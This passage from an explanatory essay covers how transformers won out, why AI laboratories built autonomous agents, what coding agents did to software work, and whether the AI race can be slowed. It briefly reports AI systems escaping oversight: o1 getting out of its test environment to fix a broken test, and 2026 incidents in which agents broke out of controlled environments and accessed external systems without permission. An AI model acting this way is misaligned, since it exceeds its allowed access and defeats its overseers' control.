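| Mamba | 1.575 | 400 |

(Mamba, from 2023, is a state-space model, a newer relative of the recurrent network that also trains in parallel.)

The old networks did about as well as the transformer in fewer training steps, but a step takes a different amount of computation in each design, so the comparison was not at equal computation. The training text, Shakespeare's works, was also tiny compared with a commercial model's training data. A difference that appears only in large models would not have shown up in this test.

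The dates matter more than the scores. Computer scientists had described the method of merging steps by 1990, and in 2018 two researchers used it to train a network almost identical to the simplified GRU. A recurrent network that suited graphics chips therefore existed within about a year of the transformer, and more than a year before OpenAI trained GPT-3. Nobody spent a comparable sum on testing how well it worked at GPT-3's size.

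### Equal computation

Measuring computation in operations rather than hours separates a design's merits from how well it suits the chips. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this for LSTMs and transformers in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained models of each type at various sizes, all with fewer than 30 million parameters, and adjusted the learning rate for each size. They then calculated how much more computation an LSTM needed to match a transformer's accuracy.

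| Comparison | Extra computation the LSTM needs |
|---|---|
| Easier accuracy target | 7.9 times |
| Harder accuracy target | 29 times |
| Typical large model of 2017 (estimate) | about 77 times |
| Typical large model of 2023 (estimate) | 352 times |

(The last row assumes an early transformer, trained with the balance of parameters and data that OpenAI recommended in 2020.)

The old LSTM lost partly because it ran slowly on graphics chips, but also because it needed more arithmetic than the transformer to reach the same result. This second disadvantage grew with the size of the project. Just as a technology in Arthur's model gains from each adopter, the transformer's lead grew as laboratories spent more on computation, so those willing to spend the most had the strongest reason to choose it.

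Gundlach and colleagues also used these results to work out where progress in algorithms had come from. They could account for a 3,360-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, out of the 22,000-fold gain that an earlier study had estimated. Because improvements multiply, they used logarithms to calculate each one's share of the 3,360-fold gain. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, or 72 per cent (ln 352 ÷ ln 3,360). The later correction to OpenAI's balance of parameters and data contributed another factor of 3.7, which raised the total to 88 per cent. Most of the other changes they tested, such as better optimisers and ways of marking word order, contributed a factor of less than two each.

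If this is right, progress depended heavily on one invention. But the figures for 2017 and 2023 come from extending a trend in tiny models to far larger ones, so a small error in the slope would change them greatly. Other researchers, including the Baidu group whose scaling laws preceded OpenAI's, had found that the choice of model design hardly affected the slope. Data selection may account for some of the unexplained progress, but Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on it.

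Gundlach and colleagues also compared the transformer with a plain LSTM of the kind available in 2012, not with newer recurrent networks. They found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, whereas many people had spent years learning how to scale transformers, and they accept that thorough tuning might narrow the gap. Some of the transformer's measured advantage may therefore come from people's accumulated skill in using it, as one would expect in a field that had become locked in.

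Their numbers allow a rough estimate of how much longer progress would have taken without the transformer. The computation used for notable models grew about 4.1 times a year, and at that rate a 352-fold increase takes a little over four years. If researchers had found nothing better than LSTMs, models in 2023 would have been about as good as transformers trained on 2019 budgets. The delay could have been longer, because LSTMs also leave much of a graphics chip's capacity unused and investors might not have kept raising budgets for weaker models. It could equally have been shorter, because researchers would have had a strong reason to try the parallel networks that already existed.

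In 2024 Nvidia researchers ran a larger test of those networks' descendants, training 8-billion-parameter models of several designs on the same data. Pure state-space models matched the transformer on many tasks but were worse at copying details from their input. A hybrid with a few attention layers did slightly better than the transformer overall. In 2025 Alibaba and Moonshot AI both released hybrids in which three of every four attention layers were recurrent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish too little about their best models for outsiders to know how closely those models still follow the 2017 design.

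### What a tie would mean

If the rivals match the transformer, other architectures could have led to similar capabilities. Google could have published a parallel recurrent network in 2017 instead, and OpenAI could have scaled that up. Chips, electricity bills and the length of document a model can handle might be different today, but companies would probably still be racing to build AGI.

If no other design matches the transformer, it won on merit, and history looks more contingent because the capability would have depended on someone finding that one design. Google's decision to publish it, the first of three decisions that Drago thinks created the race, would also matter more, since competitors would have had no good substitute.

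The evidence falls between these cases. The plain LSTM was clearly worse, but the hybrids suggest that a field without the full transformer could have come close by another path. The hybrids are not wholly independent of the transformer, since they still use some attention, which is its most important part. But researchers developed attention for translation a few years before 2017, so it would have existed without the transformer.

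### Has research narrowed?

Even if transformers were the best choice in 2017, researchers might since have stopped looking for anything better. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) cites an economic model in which researchers choose the dominant technology even when everyone would gain from keeping an alternative in development, because those who develop the alternative get little of the benefit.

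To test this, they took 1.84 million preprints posted up to August 2020, picked out those on AI, and used software to sort their vocabulary into more than 550 topics. They then calculated diversity in three main ways. One captures only how evenly papers are spread across topics, and another only how different the topics are. The third, the Rao-Stirling index, combines the two by multiplying the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them. If two topics have half the papers each and are a distance of 1 apart, the index is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. It falls to 0.09 if one topic takes 90 per cent of the papers, and to 0.05 if the split stays even but the distance shrinks to 0.2.

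By this index and by the measure of evenness, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in 2017. The measure of difference alone rose earlier and then also levelled off. Papers with at least one company author were less diverse than the rest on every measure, and averaged about twice as many citations (26 against 14). But the contrast between companies and universities was often weak when Klinger and colleagues compared individual organisations. Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, which work closely with companies, were among the least diverse.

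So research stopped broadening, which is less alarming than a collapse in diversity. It is also unclear how much this has to do with technical routes, because the topics mix methods with uses. A neural network that reads medical scans and a similar one that places advertisements both add to diversity, even though they use the same method. The rise after 2012 may therefore partly reflect one technique spreading into many fields. The data also end three months after OpenAI published GPT-3, so they miss the years in which language models became dominant.

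Chips give a more concrete reason to expect narrowing. According to Hooker, a new generation of chip typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and is worth making only if it will be used for more than three years. Manufacturers therefore design for methods that already have customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for the transformer could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and refines it repeatedly instead of writing one token after another. But researchers also influence the hardware market. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that those who write software for unusual hardware help to create demand for it. A company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres could also easily pay for a new chip if it believed in the method the chip was designed for.

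*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) extends the argument to software. AI agents now write and test a growing share of programs, and Schieferdecker argues that the kinds that fit organisations' existing tools, code and skills will succeed. She calls this the "software engineering lottery". An organisation that builds its working methods around one company's agents may find it hard to switch, even if it could easily replace the finished programs. The argument is conceptual, without measurements, and concerns how people produce software, not which AI architecture is best. If it is right, though, a new kind of AI would have to compete with habits and tools as well as with existing models.

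### Routes that nobody paid for

All the designs in these experiments are close relatives. LSTMs, state-space models and transformers are neural networks that learn by backpropagation, and in the language experiments they all learn to predict the next piece of a text. A tie between them shows that this family has more than one successful member. It reveals little about approaches outside the family, such as systems that reason with explicit rules or causal models, or chips that imitate the brain's local way of learning. (Whether a model should act as an agent is a separate choice, since developers can build agents or tools from any of these designs.)

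Such approaches never received comparable funding, so their weaker results are poor evidence that they could not have worked. Small trials may not show whether an approach would work at scale either. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was modest in small models, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms might even do worse than existing ones at a small scale but better at a large one. A laboratory that funds only the ideas that do well in small trials would reject such algorithms.

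But a lack of funding is not evidence that an approach was promising. Joshua Tenenbaum, who works on approaches modelled on human thinking, has drawn encouragement from backpropagation, which seemed useless for decades until computers became powerful enough. He said that his own field "might take another couple decades". He could be right, but supporters of any failed method could say the same. That argument is harder to make for the rule-based systems of the 1980s, which fell behind despite ample money and machines designed for their programming languages.

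## Why agents? Market demand or a chosen goal

Developers can build tools or agents from the same model, so the technical route did not determine which of the two the laboratories would make. The laboratories worked on agents for about ten years before anyone could buy a useful one. That timing doesn't fit very well with the usual explanation, which is that they built agents because customers wanted them.

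### Agents without customers

In 2007, three years before he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg and his colleague Marcus Hutter proposed measuring intelligence as an agent's average performance across every task that a computer could represent, with simpler tasks counting for more. The measure applies to a tool only if one treats the tool's answers as actions. Both men co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which still uses the measure to explain the term AGI.

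DeepMind's first well-known result, in 2013, was a program that learned to play seven Atari games from the screen pixels and the score. OpenAI started similarly. In 2016 it released Gym, a set of practice environments for agents, and then Universe, which let an agent use games and websites through a virtual screen, keyboard and mouse. The next year, researchers at Stanford and OpenAI published World of Bits, a set of browser tasks such as filling in forms, and in 2022 DeepMind trained an agent on an extended version of it. OpenAI began selling a browser agent only in January 2025.

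This history doesn't prove that either laboratory was planning to replace office workers. Games keep score automatically, which makes them convenient for reinforcement learning research, whatever its purpose.

Convenience doesn't explain how OpenAI defined its goal, however. Its April 2018 charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", and Simon Willison, a software developer, found the same wording in an archived copy from 2019. Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the Musk trial that OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft repeats the charter's definition almost word for word.

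OpenAI had said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, so the wording of the definition helped determine where Microsoft's rights ended. On a literal reading, any system that waited for approval at every step would have been pre-AGI, however much money it made.

In 2019, OpenAI had no agent that could do even one person's job. The first products to make serious money were tools: GPT-3, which continued a piece of text, and ChatGPT, which answered questions. If the laboratories had only followed customer demand in 2022, they would have built better chatbots.

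### Customers arrive

Programmers were the first large group to pay for agents. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, distinguish three generations of AI coding tools:

- Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types. GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, launched the first popular version, Copilot, in June 2022.
- Supervised agents, which spread from early 2025, edit several files and run tests while the programmer watches and approves the changes.
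- Autonomous agents take a task, work on it alone and return a finished set of changes. GitHub introduced one on 19 May 2025.

According to *Agentic Much?* (2026), almost every major AI provider released a coding agent in the spring of 2025. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that its agent, Claude Code, was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, six months after its general release.

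*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one mid-sized software company that put no limit on its developers' use of AI. Its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey, found that about a fifth of organisations, and 31 per cent of large ones, were using coding agents at scale by mid-2026.

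Some of this demand came from managers. Shopify told its staff it expected them to use AI effectively, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. Such mandates reflect what executives believe about AI, which may differ from how useful it is to the people using it. But some people wanted agents before any executive asked them to use one. In March 2023 Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released Auto-GPT, a free program that repeatedly prompted GPT-4 to choose its own next step toward a goal. It quickly became one of the most popular projects on GitHub, although it often got stuck in loops.

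GitHub is probably the best evidence that demand leads to agents. Its owner, Microsoft, had shown little interest in AGI before 2019. It named its product Copilot, suggesting an assistant to the programmer, and three years later it was selling an agent that worked alone. But by then Microsoft was using OpenAI's models and competing with companies that already sold agents, so its move to agents is not independent evidence of what customers want.

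### The person as bottleneck

In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI would and should be a tool, like Google Maps, rather than an agent. In his account, both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but a tool shows the result to a person, while an agent takes the action itself. He thought the tool would be far safer and still extraordinarily useful.

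Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people who used agents would outcompete people who used tools. His economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much speeding up part of a process speeds up the whole. Suppose a job takes a person ten hours and AI learns to do nine of them instantly. The person still needs an hour, so the job goes ten times as fast, and no improvement in the AI can make it faster.

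| Share of the job the person still does | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 10% | 10 times |
| 1% | 100 times |
| None | No limit set by the person |

The gain from removing the person grows as the AI improves. If a person and an AI each spend an hour on their parts of a job, the person accounts for half the total time. Once the AI needs only a minute, the person's hour accounts for 98 per cent. Genewein and colleagues expect the same effect across the economy, where tasks that still need people would become bottlenecks, increasing the pressure to automate them. They also see economic pressure toward autonomy when they consider whether AGI has to be agentic at all.

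Barnett and colleagues, who argue more broadly that technology's course is already fixed, use cleaning to illustrate the argument. A person using a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm still has to be in the room, but a thousand autonomous robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Barnett and colleagues therefore call the choice between agents and tools a false one.

The person can also make the result worse. In "advanced chess", each player uses a chess program. At first, strong players chose most moves themselves, but later they chose between the program's suggestions. Gwern says that from about 2007, games were increasingly decided by the human players' mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

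But many jobs, unlike chess, have no clear winner or strict time limit. Doing a job a hundred times faster is worth little if the customer needs a month to decide whether to buy the result.

### What mistakes cost

The arithmetic so far assumes that the agent does the job properly. Suppose the person in the ten-hour job earns $50 an hour. With a tool, each job takes an hour of the person's time and $5 of computing, so it costs $55. An agent working alone costs only the $5 of computing.

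Now suppose that work a person has checked still fails 1 per cent of the time, and that each failure costs $1,000 to fix. The tool then costs an average of $65 per job (55 + 0.01 × 1,000). An agent that fails 10 per cent of the time costs $105 (5 + 0.1 × 1,000), so keeping the person is cheaper. The agent is cheaper only if it fails less than 6 per cent of the time.

| Cost of one failure | The agent is cheaper if it fails less often than |
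|---|---|
| $100 | 51% |
| $1,000 | 6% |
| $10,000 | 1.5% |

Cleaning belongs near the top of this table because someone can usually redo a bad cleaning job. That makes it a favourable example for Barnett and colleagues. Gwern allows for the problem when he says people will prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse".

Reliability is harder to achieve on long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, will complete a hundred steps without error only 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9 per cent per step, it will succeed 90 per cent of the time. A modest technical improvement can therefore make an agent useful enough to sell, which may be why Auto-GPT disappointed its users in 2023 and coding agents sold so well two years later.

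Checking AI's work is expensive too. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 conversations about proposed software changes, in which human reviewers took 11.8 per cent more rounds to review AI-written code than human-written code. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the problem is general. The cost of automating work falls exponentially, but the cost of verifying it falls much less because it depends on human time. Companies therefore have a growing incentive to use unchecked work.

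This incentive is strongest when somebody else pays for the mistakes. Suppose a failure does $10,000 of damage but the company responsible pays only $1,000 of it. With an agent that fails 5 per cent of the time, the company spends $55 per job, $10 less than it would with a tool and a person checking its work. But the full cost per job, including damage the company doesn't pay for, is $505 with the agent and $155 with the tool. An agent can therefore outsell a tool that would have served society better.

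### Intelligence without a general agent

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always behave like a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. It can do better when its actions help it learn, for example when it chooses which data to study, how long to think about a problem or when to look something up.

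This argument is convincing about the best systems anyone could build with unlimited training. It is less clear that acting is the best use of a limited budget. Large language models acquired most of their knowledge by predicting fixed text, without acting, and Gwern calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. The reasoning models that followed o1 are better evidence for his argument, because reinforcement learning improved models that had already learned a great deal from text.

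Agency might be a by-product of making models more capable. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It written by opponents of the race, describes how o1 got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. It says that models trained on harder problems tend to behave more like agents, whether or not engineers want them to. It also says that laboratories build agents deliberately, because users want them and it makes business sense.

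Two proposals describe how to get most of the benefits of AGI without a general autonomous agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested that AI would develop as a large collection of services. One service might design a circuit, for example, and another test it, each with a limited task, budget and deadline. Together they could outperform people in every field, though none would need long-term goals of its own.

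Today's coding agents fit Drexler's description fairly well. They take many steps without approval, which makes them agents, but they work on one task and stop when it is done. Their sales show that customers want bounded agents, but not that anyone needs the highly autonomous system in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

The other proposal comes from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. In 2025 he and several colleagues described a "Scientist AI" that would form theories about the world and answer questions with honest probabilities, but would have no goals and take no actions. Anyone could turn it into an agent by adding a program that acts on its answers, the same step that separates Karnofsky's tools from agents. Bengio accepts that people will build agents, and proposes using Scientist AI to block an agent's actions when the risk of harm is too high. Researchers at Google DeepMind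 know of this alternative, since Genewein and colleagues cite it when they consider whether AGI has to be agentic. Nobody has yet shown that it would be as capable as an agent, or that a company could earn enough from it to survive.

### Does the market choose the right direction?

Some economists think companies put too much effort into replacing workers, even when assisting them would be worth more. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford made this case in *The Turing Trap* (2022), named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. Brynjolfsson imagines an inventor automating all the work of ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and pottery but no vaccines, because most of the improvement in living standards since then came from doing things nobody could do before. He also argues that workers lose bargaining power as machines become better substitutes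 for them. Without that power, they cannot insist on a different course, so a temporary choice of technology can become a lasting one.

The Greek example is a persuasive argument about machines that copy existing work, but a weaker one against autonomous systems that can make discoveries. Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to bring new medical cures as well as cheaper versions of what people already make.

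Daron Acemoglu of MIT gives a more general reason to doubt the market in *Distorted Innovation* (2023). Companies choose which technologies to develop by expected profit, which leaves out many of the effects on other people. An early lead also tends to grow, as in Arthur's model, because researchers build on earlier work. After years spent on automation, researchers will find the next step in automation easier than a first step elsewhere.

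Taxes are one source of distortion. Acemoglu and two colleagues estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at roughly 25 to 33 per cent, and software and equipment at only 5 to 10 per cent. Suppose a task costs $50 if a person does it and $60 if a machine does. A tax of 30 per cent on labour and 5 per cent on the machine would raise those costs to $65 and $63, so the employer would choose the machine even though it costs $10 more before tax.

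But these taxes change the decision only if the machine costs up to about 24 per cent more than the person before tax (1.30 ÷ 1.05). They may explain a good deal about why shops install self-checkout tills. If an agent can do a job for $5 that costs $55 when a person does it with a tool, the employer will choose the agent under any plausible tax system. Acemoglu's argument is therefore strongest while agents are only slightly better than people, which is also when companies decide what to develop next.

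Some supporters of assistive AI largely accept Gwern's account of competition. In *The Intelligence Curse*, L Rudolf L and Drago imagine a company in 2030 that can buy a year of a junior employee's work from an AI for $10,000, at least 80 per cent less than it pays now. After a trial, the managers find that people slow the system down and make its results worse. Companies that replace their staff, first at the bottom of the hierarchy and eventually at the top, outcompete those that don't. L Rudolf L and Drago expect existing incentives to produce this outcome, though they don't think it is inevitable.

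Drago's hope for a market in assistive tools may depend on who is buying. An employer pays for finished work and has little reason to care whether a person took part. A self-employed lawyer wants to handle more cases and stay in business, so a tool that makes her more valuable is a better purchase than an agent her clients could hire directly. There may be many such customers now, but an agent sold to her clients could still put her out of work.

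### What happened when programmers got agents

Software is the best place to test these arguments, because agents spread there first. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40 per cent. The increase was 140 per cent when developers also used supervised agents, and 180 per cent with autonomous agents.

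Adding supervised agents to autocomplete raised commits by a further 71 per cent (2.4 ÷ 1.4), while adding autonomous agents as well raised them by only another 17 per cent (2.8 ÷ 2.4). Autonomous agents were new, however, and many products now work both with and without supervision.

Much less of this work reached users. Developers worked on about 50 per cent more projects and published 30 per cent more releases. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not estimate how autonomous agents affected releases, because these agents can't release software directly. Four large app marketplaces had more new apps in total, but people did not use new apps more than before.

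Demirer and colleagues explain the loss by treating software as a series of stages, each combining the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 (at zero, extra code without extra human effort would be useless). If a stage's output depends equally on code and human effort, doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent, and unlimited code raises it by only 26 per cent (0.5^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26). This is far below Amdahl's limit of two because they hold human effort at the later stage fixed, whereas under Amdahl's law people can use the time they save.

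Gwern could reply that this is why companies will automate the later stages too. That would remove the delay in reviewing and releasing software, but people would still have no more time to try new apps. The gain from removing the last programmer may therefore be much smaller than it appears when calculated for a single job.

A study by He and colleagues examined one company using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes for review). In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

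AI did not necessarily cause all of that increase. Developers had started using AI at different times, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is a gain of 46 per cent. But the tools were not randomly assigned, and two stricter methods gave gains of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues think those methods understate a benefit that grows with practice. The estimated gain was 44 per cent in newer projects and a statistically uncertain 12 per cent in those begun before 2022.

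By the end, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written by AI, and each reviewer had twice as many to check. People reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, and left written comments on 21 per cent, down from 39 per cent, while automated review rose from 19 to 84 per cent. Gwern had described something similar in the American drone programme, where pressure of work was leading human overseers to approve decisions with little scrutiny. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so the company had little visible reason to restore the checks, although this measure misses many kinds of fault.

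AI had therefore automated most of the coding and much of the checking, but had not obviously replaced the programmers. Total pull requests grew 3.1 times, faster than output per person, so the number of people contributing code must have grown by about half. Some of the new contributors may have been managers, whose output rose most after they adopted AI. The same agent can automate a task and augment the person who used to do it as part of their job. This is equally consistent with Brynjolfsson's hopes and with the view of Barnett and colleagues that AI will assist people only until it is good enough to replace them.

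Other companies are buying agents before they report much profit from AI. Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Among organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40 per cent were using agents at scale in at least one part of the business, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22 per cent. Eighty per cent of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37 per cent attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it, about the same as the year before. These figures are respondents' own estimates, and profits may take longer to appear.

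AI has also shrunk the workforce at fewer organisations than respondents expected. In 2025, 32 per cent thought AI would shrink their organisation's workforce over the following year, and about half that share reported a year later that it had. The share expecting cuts in the next year has since risen to 39 per cent. Companies that act on this expectation will probably begin by hiring fewer beginners, as L Rudolf L and Drago predict. If they continue long enough, they may run short of experienced people who can check an agent's work, which would make it harder to return to tools that depend on such people.

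## Can the race be slowed or redirected?

Anyone who wants to slow or redirect the race has to persuade companies and governments to hold back from something they expect to profit from. Barnett and colleagues expect such efforts only to delay a technology, unless it has a good substitute or its advantages are slow to arrive. Four of their examples are useful for testing this claim.

| Technology | Good substitute? | Quick, large advantage? | Outcome |
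|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Yes | No | Italy banned it, while France built many plants |
| Human cloning | Yes, for most would-be parents | No | No confirmed case |
| Nuclear weapons | No | Yes | Nine countries have them |
| Strong encryption | No | Yes | It spread worldwide |

All four fit the rule, but some only loosely. The substitutes for nuclear power, for example, were much worse than the table suggests. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list from a research group that studies the future of AI, estimates that resisting nuclear power loses $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year. Substitutes may explain why a country could refuse nuclear power, but they don't explain why Italy refused it and France didn't, since both could buy the same coal and gas.

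Human cloning is very weak evidence on whether a technological race can be slowed, because the slow pay-off, the alternatives and widespread moral disgust would all lead people to leave it alone anyway.

Barnett and colleagues regard nuclear weapons as the true test, because no conventional weapon comes close to matching them. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas reads the record differently in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). He counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so roughly three in four of those programmes produced no lasting arsenal. A determinist can reasonably answer that many of these countries relied instead on the protection of a nuclear-armed ally, but that protection was itself a policy that governments negotiated.

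The abandoned programmes also affected which countries have nuclear weapons, but did not stop the weapons from existing. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* explains why this matters for AI. Halving the number of nuclear plants would roughly halve nuclear waste, but if a single powerful AI system could endanger everyone, restraint by most companies would not be enough.

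The American government failed to control encryption because anyone can copy a program. Officials classed it as a munition, prosecuted developers and promoted the Clipper Chip, which would let the government decrypt communications, while the software spread over the internet. People can copy a finished AI model too, but training one at the frontier takes enormous data centres, which makes it more like nuclear power. Inspecting these data centres would still be harder than inspecting reactors, because one training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine.

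### Large benefits that nobody collected

AI Impacts has studied two cases that seem to break the rule outright. The first is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. These trials offered a large, quick advantage over ordinary ones and might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. AI Impacts estimates the loss from not using them at $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives. Yet nobody ran a covid challenge trial until after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual methods.

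The second is geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. It might be worth $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century and cost a thousandth of that. Yet climate scientists and small advocacy groups have prevented even small experiments. Researchers hardly wrote about the subject for decades, until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold.

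In both cases most of the benefit would have gone to the public. Pfizer would not obviously have earned more by finishing its vaccine a month sooner, and the ethics boards that approve trials are blamed when a volunteer dies but get little credit for lives saved. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show real resistance to temptation. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that people can forgo enormous gains that would go mostly to others. AI companies expect to profit, so these cases offer less hope of restraint than the sums involved suggest.

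The geoengineering taboo also worked because the field was small and young. AI was in a similar position when DeepMind started in 2010, but many thousands of people have since built careers on it.

### Why refusals are hard to count

AI Impacts staff find cases for their *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by brainstorming, asking other people, searching the literature and picking promising examples. They have investigated three, including nuclear power, and list about a dozen others, from airships to fracking, that they have not checked. Maas lists about 160 candidates, many of which also need more work.

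These lists have the opposite fault to the lists of multiple discoveries. They include only technologies that people turned down, so they can show that refusal is possible but not how common it is. Nobody knows how many such temptations people have faced in total. If all of Maas's 160 cases hold up, people refused 80 per cent of the technologies if there were 200 temptations, but only 8 per cent if there were 2,000.

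Maas thinks the first number is also too low. People remember weapons that were built and treaties that failed, but weapons that were planned and never built get little mention and may leave no record. Historians may also assume that an abandoned project could never have worked. It is easy to assume this about Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

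But some of the cases are doubtful for the opposite reason. Maas counts the end of the American government's Strategic Computing Initiative in the early 1990s as restraint, but the programme had failed by its own standards, and giving up on something that doesn't work is not restraint. He attributes the decline of the electric car after the 1900s to buyers who found petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring. The weak batteries of the time seem at least as good an explanation. In the forum version of his essay, *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, he admits that many cases need further analysis and says he does not yet think restraint is warranted for AI.

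His best cases show how strongly beliefs can affect the development of technology. In one, nobody in England pursued mechanised sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The false belief in a missile gap had the opposite effect, accelerating an arms race.

Maas also describes what made it easier for one country or organisation to stop alone: a distant and uncertain result with nothing to sell in the meantime, a single institution in charge, or a public that disliked the idea. He thinks these conditions are weak or absent in AI. Before 2020, however, the laboratories had almost nothing to sell and no certain result in sight, so stopping would probably have been much easier then, though few people saw any reason to.

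### Making the alternative cheaper

If people can refuse a technology that has a good substitute, they can also try to create the substitute. Drago calls this differential technological development, which means speeding up a safer technology so that it is ready in time to compete with a more harmful one. His main example is renewable energy.

In 2000, Germany began guaranteeing solar panel owners about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, several times the market price, for twenty years. By the mid-2010s, German customers were paying more than €20 billion a year in surcharges to support renewable electricity. Guarantees like these gave manufacturers, increasingly in China, a reason to build bigger factories. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that electricity from a new large solar plant cost an average of 46 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and 4.4 cents in 2023, when the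 fossil-fuel alternative cost about 10 cents.

Prices fell because manufacturers learn by producing. Suppose solar power costs 40 cents and coal 10, and each doubling of the total number of panels lowers the cost of solar by a fifth. Solar becomes cheaper than coal after seven doublings (40 × 0.8⁷ ≈ 8.4), and until then subsidies have to cover the difference. If the first doubling needs $30 million, the fifth needs $102 million, because buyers want sixteen times as many panels, which more than offsets the smaller price gap. The seventh needs only $31 million and the eighth nothing. The annual bill is therefore likely to be highest, and to look most wasteful, shortly before the policy succeeds.

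The cost of nuclear power fell with experience until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition began to reduce the number of new plants. With fewer plants to build, engineers learned less about building them cheaply and safely. In the United States, safety rules eventually raised construction costs about tenfold.

Solar power is also a real-world example of the subsidised rescue in Arthur's model. Governments had to pay the subsidy, because no company could have recovered the cost once its competitors sold cheap panels too.

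AI would be harder to redirect. Electricity from solar panels can directly replace electricity from coal, but an assistive tool is not a full substitute for an agent, because the employer still has to pay the person who uses it. Agents and assistive tools also run on the same models, so a subsidy that paid for better models would help both, whereas better solar panels do not improve coal plants. Solar power took about twenty years to become competitive after Germany introduced its guarantee, and many people in AI expect AGI in much less time.

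Redirection doesn't necessarily stop the original technology, either. Renewables produced about a third of the world's electricity in 2024, not close to half as Drago says, and people burned more coal that year than ever before. A successful programme for assistive AI might similarly leave the world with better tools and just as many autonomous agents.

### Pledges and pauses in 2026

In February, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic maintained that its commitment to safety had not changed. But the new condition rests on the determinist's argument that stopping is pointless if others will carry on.

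In July the frontier laboratories signed a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios considered "pacing" blander than the alternatives. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the mood that August to a yellow flag in motor racing, when every driver slows down and nobody may overtake, but pointed out that the laboratories had made no formal agreement to slow.

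The pauses came after AI agents had broken out of controlled environments and accessed external computer systems without permission. AI Impacts found that people cite accidents like Fukushima decades later when they argue against a technology, so the AI incidents may influence opinion for longer than they halt work.

OpenAI paused first, announcing on 18 August that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it improved its monitoring and security. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs continued throughout. In early September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

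On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for independent evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies and international cooperation, and committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators. According to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman also promised to admit evaluators, but Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown.

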